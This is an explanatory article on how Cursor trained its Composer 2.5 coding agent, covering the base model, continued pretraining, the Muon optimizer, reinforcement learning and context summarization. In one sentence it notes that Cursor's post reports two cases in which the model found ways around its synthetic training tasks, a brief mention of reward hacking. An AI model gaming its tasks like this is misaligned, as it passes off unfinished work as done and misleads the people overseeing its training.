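# Cursor's Composer 2.5: how the coding model was trained, how it scored, what it cost and how it was received

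## What Composer 2.5 is and the background needed to follow it

Composer 2.5 is a large language model for programming. Anysphere, a San Francisco company that trades under the name of its code editor, Cursor, released it on May 18, 2026. The model works as a coding agent. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the model reads and edits source files and runs commands by itself until it has an answer or a finished change. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published for anyone to download.

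In the blog post *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor said the new model was better at long tasks than Composer 2, then two months old, followed complex instructions more reliably and was "more pleasant to collaborate with". Benchmarks can test the first two claims, but Cursor conceded that they poorly capture communication style and effort calibration, which means spending little work on easy requests and more on hard ones. Cursor told users in a forum announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, that the model became the editor's default on the day of its release.

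Cursor does not sell Composer 2.5 apart from its own products. Its product page, *Composer*, lists the desktop app, the web and mobile versions, the command line, and a software kit that developers can use to build their own agents on the model. Blockchain.News noted that the model has no standalone API, which is how outside programs call most commercial models. Outsiders who test Composer 2.5 are therefore nearly always testing it together with Cursor's software. In an early exception, Elon Musk's AI company, which goes by both xAI and SpaceXAI, added the model to its own coding tool, Grok Build, and announced this in *Composer 2.5*.

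SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). On November 30, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor had become Grok Build and kept its agent software. Composer 2.5 is still available, and Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists it among the company's own models, beside three versions of Grok.

### What a coding agent does with a bug report

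One example of this work is a real request that the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) uses as a sample test task. An engineer at Cursor had a program that sends off a scoring job and tries again if the job fails. The engineer wrote that the program had ended with the message "failed after 3 attempts", even though the second and third attempts had succeeded. The engineer pointed to about 35 lines of one file and a set of logs, and asked for a fix. The report includes the request and the cause of the bug. The steps between them, as described here, are typical of such a task and are not taken from a transcript.

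The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and working environment. It first assembles the model's input, a text containing general instructions, the format for using tools, information about recently opened files, earlier messages and the new request. The model processes this text as tokens, units that are often only part of a word, and writes its output one token at a time.

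A language model can only produce text, so it cannot open a file directly. Instead, it writes a tool call, a short passage in a fixed format that specifies a tool and what to do with it. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads. Composer 2 had tools for reading and editing files, running commands, searching the code by exact wording or by meaning, and searching the web.

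In this case the agent would begin with the retry loop, which looks correct, and then read the logs, where warnings from unrelated services could mislead it. The fault is in version 0.20.2 of esbuild, a build tool that translates newer JavaScript into an older form, and not in the engineer's file. The program uses a recent keyword that cleans up a resource automatically, and esbuild's translation stores the error from a failed attempt in a variable that nothing resets. When the second attempt succeeds, the error from the first is raised again, so the second looks like a failure too. An agent that has found this can rewrite the line or change the version of esbuild, run the tests, correct its edit if one fails, and explain the cause and the change to the engineer.

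A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all its messages and tool calls. A small fix may take a handful of calls, while Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* describes tasks that require hundreds of actions. Everything the model considers at a given moment has to fit in its context window, which holds 200,000 tokens for Composer 2.5, according to Cursor's documentation page *Composer 2.5*. Logs and test output fill that space quickly.

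### The model and the two kinds of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A conventional model uses all of them to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts. In each layer, a small gating component scores the experts and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The model underlying Composer 2 sends each token to 8 of 384 experts. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the model for Cursor during training, gave these figures in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion, or about 3 percent, are active for any one token. It can therefore store far more than a 32-billion-parameter model without needing much more computation per token.

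Pretraining gives a model its general knowledge. The model predicts the next token in a huge collection of existing text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Moonshot AI pretrained Kimi K2.5, and Cursor then continued the pretraining on mostly code. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, pointed out in the same podcast that a model trained this way learns to write code but does not necessarily learn to tell correct code from incorrect code.

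Reinforcement learning addresses that weakness. The model attempts a task in a working copy of a codebase. A program or another model then scores the result, and this score is called the reward. The training algorithm changes the weights to make the behavior that led to high rewards more likely. For the bug above, the reward could simply be whether the tests pass. Cursor's rewards for Composer 2 also covered how succinct the code was and how well it followed good engineering practice. A single reward for a whole rollout is a problem because it does not show which of several hundred steps raised or lowered it.

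Researchers call the model in this setting the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next step a probability. The Composer 2 team writes it as

πθ(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

which is the probability of taking action aᵢ, given the task x and all earlier actions a and tool responses y. The letter θ stands for the weights. After reading the retry loop, for example, a policy might give a probability of 50 percent to opening the logs and 50 percent to editing the file at once. Training might move these to 90 and 10.

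KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. For distributions q and p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

where the sum runs over all the options x. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. With the new probabilities as q and the old ones as p, the example gives 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping q and p gives about 0.51, so the order matters. In training Composer 2, Cursor used the measure to restrain how far reinforcement learning could move the policy. Composer 2.5 brought a further use: the training pulls the model's probabilities toward those it produces after reading a short hint, and KL divergence is the gap that this training tries to close.

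### From Composer 1 to Composer 2.5

Cursor released four Composer models in less than seven months. Composer 1 appeared on October 29, 2025, with version 2.0 of the editor. Its main attraction was speed. Cursor said in its launch post, *Composer*, that the model generated text four times faster than models of similar ability, but acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 outperformed it. Willison (2025), in *Composer*, noted that Cursor did not say whether it had trained the model from scratch or started from someone else's, and that one of its researchers avoided the question when users asked.

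Composer 1.5 followed on February 9, 2026, according to the company announcement reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026). Cursor kept the same pretrained model and scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold. It reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that this later training took more computation than pretraining the base model. The new version could write out its reasoning before acting. It could also summarize its work when the context window filled up and continue from the summary.

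Composer 2, released on March 19, 2026, was the first version for which Cursor used continued pretraining. It scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a private benchmark that Cursor makes from real coding sessions, up from 38.0 for Composer 1 and 44.2 for Composer 1.5. Cursor said the continued pretraining gave reinforcement learning a much stronger starting point. Some of the gain may also have come from the new base model, Kimi K2.5, which did not exist when Composer 1 came out and which Cursor adopted between versions 1.5 and 2.

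Composer 2.5 kept that base. It differs from Composer 2 in the training that Cursor added, above all the method of correcting single mistakes with hints and a set of synthetic tasks (training problems made by software or a model) 25 times as large as Composer 2's. It is the latest model with the Composer name. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5, the next model Cursor helped to train, came out on July 8, 2026. Cursor removed the pages on Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 from its documentation the same day, according to the change log in Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

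### Why Cursor trains its own models

Cursor released its first coding assistant in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026). For years its main business was an editor that let programmers use models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. By March 2026 it had more than a million daily users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026).

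Cursor's suppliers had meanwhile become competitors. Anthropic sells the coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI sells Codex, and both can offer their own models on terms that a reseller cannot match. The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2* cites a reported estimate by Cursor that a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription could consume about $5,000 worth of computation. Cursor had to pay for the models it resold, and it was reportedly losing money on consumer subscriptions while business contracts sustained it. Having its own model gave Cursor some control over both price and supply. Supply turned out to be a real risk, as IDC (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would end Cursor's direct access to its models on November 12. But that decision followed the sale to SpaceX, so it does not prove that OpenAI would have cut off an independent Cursor.

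The company's own explanations are more about the product. Its experience with Cursor Tab, a small model that completes code as the programmer types, suggested that developers want the most capable model that is still fast enough not to interrupt their work. Cassano added that a model's weights can hold only so much, somewhat like a storage drive, and that Cursor needs them only for software engineering inside Cursor. A model that gives up everything else can be smaller and cheaper for the same quality of code. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that the model "won't help you do your taxes."

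Sonya Huang, who hosted the podcast, objected that earlier coding models had been small and specialized, and that larger models trained on all kinds of text had overtaken them at coding too. Cassano replied that the big laboratories also train heavily on code, so their models are partly specialized, and that Cursor was also scaling up by training its model on more data of one kind. His reply is reasonable, but Composer 2's abilities also depend in part on broad training, because it started as a general-purpose model with a trillion parameters that Moonshot AI had already paid to train.

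Another reason to train a model is to fit it to Cursor's harness. Cassano said that some of Cursor's tools behave in ways that are hard to describe briefly in written instructions, but that a model that has used them extensively during reinforcement learning needs little description. Other laboratories have no particular reason to train their models on Cursor's tools.

### The Composer 2 report and the Composer 2.5 post

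Most of what outsiders know about the training comes from two Cursor documents. One is the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, a 23-page research paper that predates Composer 2.5. It covers the choice of Kimi K2.5, the continued pretraining, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the rewards for style and efficiency, the design of CursorBench, and the computing systems that supported this work.

Cursor's post on Composer 2.5 is far shorter; the company lists it as a seven-minute read. It covers what was new: the textual hints, the synthetic tasks, two cases in which the model found a way around those tasks, and a technique for spreading part of the pretraining work over many processors.

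*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes Composer 2.5 as the product of the Composer 2 recipe with some updates. That is a fair description of the general plan, but the two models were trained with different optimizers, the algorithms that turn prediction errors into changes to a model's weights. For continued pretraining, the Composer 2 team used AdamW, while the Composer 2.5 post describes using Muon.

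## The base model and the further pretraining

Moonshot AI pretrained Kimi K2.5 in two rounds. The first trained Kimi K2, a text model, on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Moonshot's Kimi Team reported in *Kimi K2* (2025). The second started from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, near the end of the first. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) reports that this round added about 15 trillion tokens of text, images and video, with more weight on code. The team then lengthened the training sequences in steps from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens so that the model could use long inputs.

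The model has 61 layers, and all but one of them contain 384 experts. The gating component picks eight of these experts for each token, and each of these layers also has one shared expert that processes every token. Based on the dimensions on NVIDIA (2026)'s model card, each of the 384 experts consists of three matrices of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. Across 60 layers, these experts hold 1.01 trillion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. Almost all the weights that Cursor later had to train and divide among its processors are therefore expert weights.

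Kimi K2 has relatively few attention heads, which saves computation on long inputs. This suits coding agents particularly well, because they do most of their work with a context full of files and logs. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one, and each layer runs several attention heads side by side, each with its own weights. Moonshot gave Kimi K2 64 heads per layer, half as many as DeepSeek-V3, whose design it otherwise followed closely. With 128,000 tokens of input, 128 heads would have required 83 percent more computation. In the Kimi Team's smaller experiments, doubling the heads improved the prediction error by only 0.5 to 1.2 percent.

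Moonshot released versions of Kimi K2 from before and after its final training, but only the finished version of K2.5, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unless Moonshot gave Cursor an unpublished checkpoint, Composer's "base model" was already a working assistant and agent.

### How Cursor chose Kimi K2.5

Before training Composer 2, Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5. It left out benchmarks of agent abilities because reinforcement learning can change those abilities drastically. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes three tests of the models' existing knowledge and ability to keep track of information.

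To measure coding knowledge, Cursor built a set of questions called FreshBench. It searched the records of earlier Composer models for moments when the model had to read a library's source code or search the web to continue, a step a model can skip if it already knows the answer. Cursor turned these moments into questions and had a web-searching agent check the answers.

In the state-tracking test, a model gets a file and a long series of edits and must write out the final file. Cursor adapted the test from a public benchmark, LoCoDiff, using its own code. It counted how many characters the answer was off by, because a right-or-wrong score depended too much on single-character slips.

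The last test was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text. It starts from the negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which adds up the model's surprise at each token xₜ given the tokens before it. Perplexity is exp(NLL / N) for a text of N tokens. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens. Cursor used its private codebase, which the candidates were unlikely to have seen in training, and published the total NLL. The total is the better figure for comparing models that divide text into tokens differently.

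| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking, in characters (lower is better) | NLL of Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

Kimi K2.5 led only on coding knowledge. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the other two tests, and its NLL was about 15 percent lower than Kimi's. Cursor said it chose Kimi for its strong overall performance and for other reasons, including how efficiently the model ran on Cursor's infrastructure. It gave no figures for that efficiency.

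Kimi's weaker state-tracking result is only slight evidence against it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was off by 103 characters, worse than all three candidates, yet it had the highest CursorBench score in the same report. The perplexity result matters more, because Cursor's case for continued pretraining depends on better code prediction leading to a better agent. But continued pretraining lowers perplexity, so Cursor could expect to make up some of the difference itself.

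### Composer 2's continued pretraining

Cursor's continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5 had three phases. Cursor used most of the computation in the first phase, on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter second phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens. In the last and shortest phase, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce example solutions to selected coding tasks.

Training on shorter sequences first saves computation. Attention relates each token to all the tokens before it, so a sequence eight times as long needs about 64 times as many comparisons, or eight times as many per token. A model can learn most facts about programming languages and libraries from shorter sequences, but it needs long ones to practice connecting distant parts of a codebase. The late phase also returned training to the full length that Moonshot had prepared the model for.

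The training ran on NVIDIA B300 GPUs and used MXFP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, with a shared scale for each block of 32 numbers. Throughout the run, Cursor measured the loss, the average prediction error per token, on its own codebase. The loss fell log-linearly, meaning each doubling of the training lowered it by roughly the same amount, so the model kept improving but each further gain took more training.

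Cursor used the same stage to make the finished model faster. It added multi-token prediction layers, which use little compute to predict several tokens ahead. The full model checks these predictions together and keeps the ones consistent with its own probabilities, so it can produce more than one token per pass. Cursor attached these layers, untrained, to a checkpoint from the middle of the run and trained them to match the full model's probabilities. In the long-sequence and fine-tuning phases, it trained them jointly with the rest of the model.

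### Whether lower loss makes a better agent

The Composer 2 team tested whether getting better at predicting code also makes a model a better agent. They used a much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token.

The team gave this model three amounts of continued pretraining, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They then fine-tuned each resulting checkpoint on a small dataset and put it through an identical reinforcement learning run. Checkpoints with lower loss after fine-tuning had higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement learning steps.

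In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's blog summary of the work, Rush concluded that better base knowledge reliably turns into a better agent. Three checkpoints are weak support for "reliably", since they would fall in the predicted order one time in six even if loss had no bearing on reward. The checkpoints with lower loss had also seen more code, so the experiment cannot show whether loss itself is a good guide. Another mixture of data might reach the same loss and produce a worse agent. A comparison after a fixed number of steps could also reflect an early advantage that would disappear with longer reinforcement learning.

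Applying the result to Composer requires the further assumption that it holds for a much larger and more general model. Kimi K2.5 has about 35 times as many total parameters as Qwen3-Coder and ten times as many active ones. It is also a general model, whereas Qwen3-Coder had already specialized in code. The effect plausibly goes in the same direction at the larger scale, since an agent that knows a library does not have to look it up, but three small runs are not enough to predict its size.

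The full-scale results do not isolate the effect of the continued pretraining either. In Cursor's harness, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on CursorBench, 25.3 points below Composer 2, but Composer 2's gain comes from continued pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Separating the two would require a score for Kimi K2.5 with Cursor's reinforcement learning but without the extra pretraining, which Cursor has not published.

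### Muon in place of AdamW

The only change to the further pretraining that Cursor described for Composer 2.5 was a switch from AdamW to Muon, along with the computing methods that make Muon practical.

An optimizer starts from the gradient, which holds one number for each weight and shows how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. AdamW treats every weight separately. It keeps a running average of the weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and uses the second to scale the step, so that weights with consistently small gradients still move. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights as one object. Its update is

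Mₖ = μMₖ₋₁ + Gₖ

Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ − η polar(Mₖ)

where W is the weight matrix, G its gradient, M the momentum and k the number of the step. The learning rate η sets the size of the update.

Momentum carries over part of the earlier gradients. With μ = 0.95, a gradient that stays the same from step to step builds up to 20 times its size, while one that keeps changing sign largely cancels itself out. This preserves persistent trends in the updates and removes much of the noise from individual batches of data.

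The polar operation performs the orthogonalization. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V give sets of perpendicular directions and Σ contains the singular values, which are the matrix's strengths in those directions. Orthogonalization keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to 1, leaving UVᵀ. For example, if the momentum has a singular value of 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in another, orthogonalization makes the updates in both directions equal, when the first would otherwise be nine times as large as the second.

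Computing U and V exactly would take too long at every step, so Muon uses an approximation, the Newton–Schulz iteration. Its simplest form replaces a matrix X with 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. This leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value s to

1.5s − 0.5s³

One such step turns 0.9 into 0.9855 and 0.1 into 0.1495. The smaller value reaches 0.66 after five steps and 0.97 after seven.

PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks, has a version of Muon that uses a different polynomial by default, 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵. It raises small values much faster, taking 0.1 to 0.34 in a single step, but it does not settle at 1. Five steps turn 0.9 and 0.1 into about 0.68 and 0.71. Having nearly equal values matters more for training than reaching 1, because the learning rate can make up for a common factor. Cursor has not said which polynomial it uses. PyTorch also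 restricts Muon to the matrices in a network's hidden layers and recommends a standard method such as AdamW for the remaining parameters, so training a model with Muon usually involves a second optimizer as well.

Cursor did not explain the switch either, but it probably wanted to match the optimizer used for the base model. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 with MuonClip, a version of Muon that also shrinks certain attention weights when the scores they produce grow too large. The Kimi Team recommended Muon for further training of K2 because its earlier work had found that a model pretrained with Muon performs best when it is also fine-tuned with Muon. By that advice, AdamW was a poor match for Composer 2. Cursor has not published a comparison of the two optimizers on its own data, so the benefit to Composer 2.5 is unknown.

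### Heads, experts and shards

Software often stores the weights of all the attention heads in a layer as one large matrix, and those of all the experts as one large block, but Cursor runs Newton–Schulz orthogonalization on each head and each expert separately.

For example, two heads might each have a single row of weights, with momentum that points in the same direction but has strength 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. Stacked together, they form a matrix with only one direction. Orthogonalization scales that direction to 1 and leaves the heads at about 0.99 and 0.11, so the first still receives nine times the update of the second. Orthogonalizing each head separately brings both to 1, which keeps the storage format, which has no meaning for the model, from influencing the training.

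AdamW does a few simple operations per weight, whereas Newton–Schulz multiplies whole matrices. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical post on a faster version of the procedure, puts the share of total training time spent on Newton–Schulz at 2 to 17 percent, depending on the setup. Most of the Newton–Schulz computation is for the experts. Kimi K2.5 has three matrices for each of 384 experts in 60 layers, or about 69,000 matrices to process per update. With the usual five steps on each, the post's formula gives roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations.

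The model is too large for one GPU, so each GPU stores only a piece, or shard, of each matrix. AdamW can update each shard separately, but Newton–Schulz needs the complete matrix. Cursor therefore has the GPUs exchange shards to assemble complete matrices. For example, if four GPUs each hold a quarter of matrices A, B, C and D, they trade quarters until the first has all of A, the second all of B, and so on. Each GPU orthogonalizes its matrix, and a second exchange sends the resulting quarters back to the GPUs that store them.

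The exchanges run in the background, so the GPUs can compute one batch of matrices while another waits for the network. The result is the same as running Muon on undivided matrices. Cursor reports that the optimizer step takes 0.2 seconds for the trillion-parameter model, but it did not give the number of GPUs or the length of a complete training step, so the figure does not show what share of training time Muon takes.

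### Two layouts on the same GPUs

Cursor also arranges expert and non-expert weights differently across its GPUs. Both use hybrid sharded data parallelism (HSDP), in which each group of GPUs splits one copy of the weights among its members, the groups process different data, and they then combine their gradients. The non-expert weights are relatively small, so Cursor splits them over small groups, often within one machine or rack, where communication is fast. It splits the expert weights over larger groups, which also spreads the work of orthogonalizing them across more GPUs.

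Separate layouts also help with two other ways of dividing the work. Context parallelism (CP) splits a long sequence among GPUs, so CP=2 means two GPUs share each sequence. Expert parallelism (EP) divides the experts among GPUs, so with EP=8 each GPU handles 48 of a layer's 384 experts. A single layout needs a separate GPU for each combination of sequence half and expert group, or 2 × 8 = 16 GPUs.

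With two layouts, eight GPUs are enough. During attention they work as four pairs, each with its own sequence. When the layer reaches its experts, the same eight GPUs act as one group and send each token to the GPUs that hold the experts assigned to it. This works because attention and the experts run one after the other within a layer, and because an expert processes each token independently of the rest of its sequence. The saving applies only to the smallest group that can run this arrangement, and the training as a whole still takes far more than eight GPUs.

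Cursor presented this among Composer 2.5's improvements, but part of it is older. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* already describes separate layouts for expert and other weights, and the same CP=2 and EP=8 settings for continued pretraining. The newer part of Cursor's account is how Muon's exchanges fit into that arrangement.

### What remains unclear about Composer 2.5's pretraining

Cursor wrote that Composer 2.5 is "built on the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2". This could mean that Cursor went back to Kimi K2.5 and repeated the continued pretraining with Muon, or equally that it further trained the weights from Composer 2's continued pretraining, which also descend from Kimi K2.5. The change of optimizer suggests that Cursor did at least some new pretraining, but doesn't show which weights it started from.

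A fresh start would have replaced all of Composer 2's AdamW training, while a continuation would have added new training on top of it. Cursor has not published the loss before and after the further pretraining, so outsiders cannot tell how much this stage contributed to the improvement over Composer 2.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Even for Composer 2, Cursor described the pretraining data only as a large mix dominated by code, without naming its sources. It is also unknown whether Composer 2.5 went through the same three phases as Composer 2, with the same sequence lengths.

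## Reinforcement learning on long coding sessions

After the further pretraining, Cursor trained both models with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Most of the published details come from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 followed the same recipe.

In its post on Composer 2.5, Cursor says that the reward covered the whole rollout, that rollouts could reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that it selected and created harder tasks as training went on. It does not mention the advantage formula, self-summaries, asynchronous training or the replay of expert routing. Those details are documented only for Composer 2, but they probably apply to Composer 2.5 too, because Cursor had little reason to rebuild a working system two months later for a model with the same base.

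### One training step

A step starts with a task from a collection that reflects what developers most often ask of Cursor. The system opens several copies of the task's codebase, and the model attempts the task separately in each. The model picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the attempts soon diverge. For example, it may read the logs first in one attempt and immediately edit a file in another. Cursor used the same number of attempts for every task but did not publish that number. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Dzhulgakov mentioned 16 and 128 as examples. He also said that a session might take about 50 turns and five to ten minutes, or longer for harder tasks.

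Each finished attempt then receives a reward, mainly for the state in which it left the code, with smaller rewards and penalties for behavior. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal in the podcast. The trainer turns the rewards into advantages, which show how much better or worse each attempt did than the group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

Here Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and G is the number of attempts. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of the task's difficulty. A reward of 0.6 may be excellent on a task where the average is 0.2 but poor on one where the average is 0.9.

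In its basic form, the update follows the direction

Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log πθ(token t of attempt i)

where the inner sum runs over the tokens that the model wrote. The gradient ∇ log πθ is the change in the weights that makes a token more probable. A positive advantage pushes every token of the attempt up and a negative one pushes every token down, whatever each token contributed. Cursor applied the update to all of Composer 2's weights, using the Adam optimizer. The switch to Muon in Composer 2.5 concerned continued pretraining, and Cursor has not said which optimizer the newer model's reinforcement learning used.

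Cursor never repeated a task, which kept the model from memorizing solutions. If all attempts at a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens more often as the model improves, because it succeeds on every attempt at more of the tasks. In the later stages of Composer 2's training, Cursor therefore sampled harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns and the amount of reasoning in the rollouts.

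### Two departures from GRPO

The method is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training language models on checkable tasks. Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and each attempt's contribution by its length in tokens. Cursor left out both divisions, following *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which called the corrected algorithm Dr. GRPO.

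Dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble when the attempts are nearly equal. Suppose four attempts all solve a task, but one has a slightly clumsy style, and the rewards are 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98. The mean is 0.995, so the last attempt has an advantage of −0.015. The standard deviation is about 0.00866, and dividing by it turns −0.015 into −1.73. (This is the population formula; the sample formula gives −1.5.)

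If the last attempt had failed completely, with a reward of 0, its advantage after division would also have been −1.73. GRPO would therefore penalize a small lapse in style as heavily as a broken program. Without the division, the advantage is −0.015 for the lapse in style and −0.75 for the broken program, a fiftyfold difference. Cursor's rewards for style and brevity make such small differences in reward likely, especially once the model solves most of its training tasks.

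On tasks that an attempt simply passes or fails, the case against the division is weaker. If a model solves a task with probability p, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], so dividing by it gives the task a weight of

1 / √[p(1 − p)]

That is 2 for a task the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1 percent or 99 percent of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of p. Both goals aim for a model that solves every task, but they distribute the training effort differently. A developer might reasonably want extra weight on tasks the model almost never solves, but it is harder to justify for tasks the model almost always solves.

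Dividing by length has a different side effect. If two failed attempts have the same advantage but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000, GRPO gives each token of the longer one a tenth of the penalty, so the model learns to produce longer wrong answers. Among successes, the shorter ones get a stronger push per token. Liu and colleagues found that removing the two divisions stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer while preserving accuracy in mathematics. The effect could be larger for a coding agent, whose rollouts range from a few tool calls to hundreds. The drawback of the change is that a long rollout then contributes more to the total update than a short one.

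Cursor also departed from many open-source implementations in how it estimated the KL divergence that restrains the policy. Computing the divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible text, so trainers estimate it from the sampled tokens. With r = p(x)/q(x), where q is the distribution that produced the sample, two unbiased estimators are

k₁ = −log r

k₃ = (r − 1) − log r

k₃ varies less than k₁ when the distributions p and q are close, which explains its popularity, but it varies widely when they are far apart. For a token with probability 0.01 under q and 0.9 under p, k₁ is about −4.5 and k₃ about 84.5. A few such tokens can dominate the k₃ estimate, so Cursor used k₁.

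### Working past the context window

A rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens may not fit in a 200,000-token context window. Many harnesses handle this with compaction, which shortens the older part of the history. The harness either uses a separate prompt to have a model write a summary or drops the oldest text. Both methods can lose information the agent needs later.

Cursor made compaction, which it calls self-summarization, part of the training. This is the main mechanism that lets Composer work on long tasks. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe a loop in which the model works until its context reaches a set length. The harness then inserts a request to summarize, and the model reasons about what to keep before writing the summary. The model resumes work in a fresh context that holds the summary and some recorded state, such as the current plan and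 the remaining tasks. The loop repeats when that context fills up.

During training, the whole chain counts as one rollout and receives one final reward. The advantage applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. If a summary omits the name of a failing test and the later work goes wrong as a result, the low reward makes similar summaries less likely. The model also learns to use its summaries, because the later actions in a successful chain depend on them. Cassano said in the podcast that Cursor pushed rollouts to millions of tokens this way. If each context ended at 80,000 tokens, a rollout of one million tokens would be a chain of about 13 contexts.

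Because all the summaries in a chain share one reward, training reinforces a bad summary if the chain succeeds and penalizes a good one if it fails. Over many rollouts, better summaries should receive higher rewards on average, but longer chains add more noise.

Cassano and Rush compared the trained summaries with a carefully tuned compaction prompt on difficult software tasks, triggering compaction at either 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. The conventional prompt ran to thousands of tokens, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and produced summaries averaging more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needed little more than a request to summarize the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. Composer's summaries halved the error caused by compaction.

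The two researchers also published a summary from one of the runs. The task, from the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, was to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. An early research version of Composer solved it in 170 turns, at one point condensing more than 100,000 tokens into this summary of about 1,000. The summary lists the simulator's unusual system call numbers, the changes made to the simulator, a warning not to strip symbols from the finished program, and the file paths. It also notes that no image had appeared yet and suggests where to look for the cause. An agent starting from this summary could avoid repeating most of the failed experiments.

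Self-summarization also reduced the number of rollouts that hit the maximum length. Some teams exclude such rollouts from the update, since an unfinished attempt is not necessarily a bad one. In small tests, Cursor saw no benefit from excluding them and kept them in.

### Why the samples go stale

In the simplest arrangement, the trainer waits for all the rollouts to finish, updates the model, and then waits again for the new model to produce the next set, so one slow rollout can delay the whole process. Dzhulgakov estimated that this arrangement leaves half the computing capacity idle.

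Composer 2's training was asynchronous, with some GPUs continuously generating rollouts while others trained on the finished ones. By the time a long rollout reached the trainer, the model had changed, so the rollout came from an older policy. Researchers call such rollouts stale, or off-policy.

Staleness matters because the update rule is designed for samples from the current policy. Suppose an older version chose a certain command half the time and the current version chooses it 5 percent of the time. The command then appears ten times too often in the old rollouts, and much of the training goes toward correcting or reinforcing a choice the model now rarely makes. Large gaps like this can make training unstable.

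Cursor's main remedy was to keep the gap small by sending new weights to the generating GPUs during rollouts. For example, a session might last 40 minutes while training produces a new version of the model every ten. If the session keeps its original weights, all its tokens are four versions old when it ends. If the weights are updated during the session, tokens from the first ten minutes are still four versions old, but those from the last ten are only one version old.

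Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, tested a similar technique on a 7-billion-parameter model with math problems. On 128 GPUs, their system reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional one that made 32 updates from each large batch of samples. Conventional training diverged at 64 updates per batch. The factor of two is approximate because they partly estimated the conventional system's speed from smaller runs. Each rollout was a single long answer, without the pauses for tool calls that a coding session involves.

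Frequent updates require moving a very large model quickly. According to Dzhulgakov, a training step took five to fifteen minutes and produced a new set of weights, about a terabyte in size. The training cluster could not simply send all of it, because the GPUs that generated rollouts were in separate clusters in the United States and Europe. When demand was low, some GPUs from the pool serving Composer 1.5 to customers also generated rollouts.

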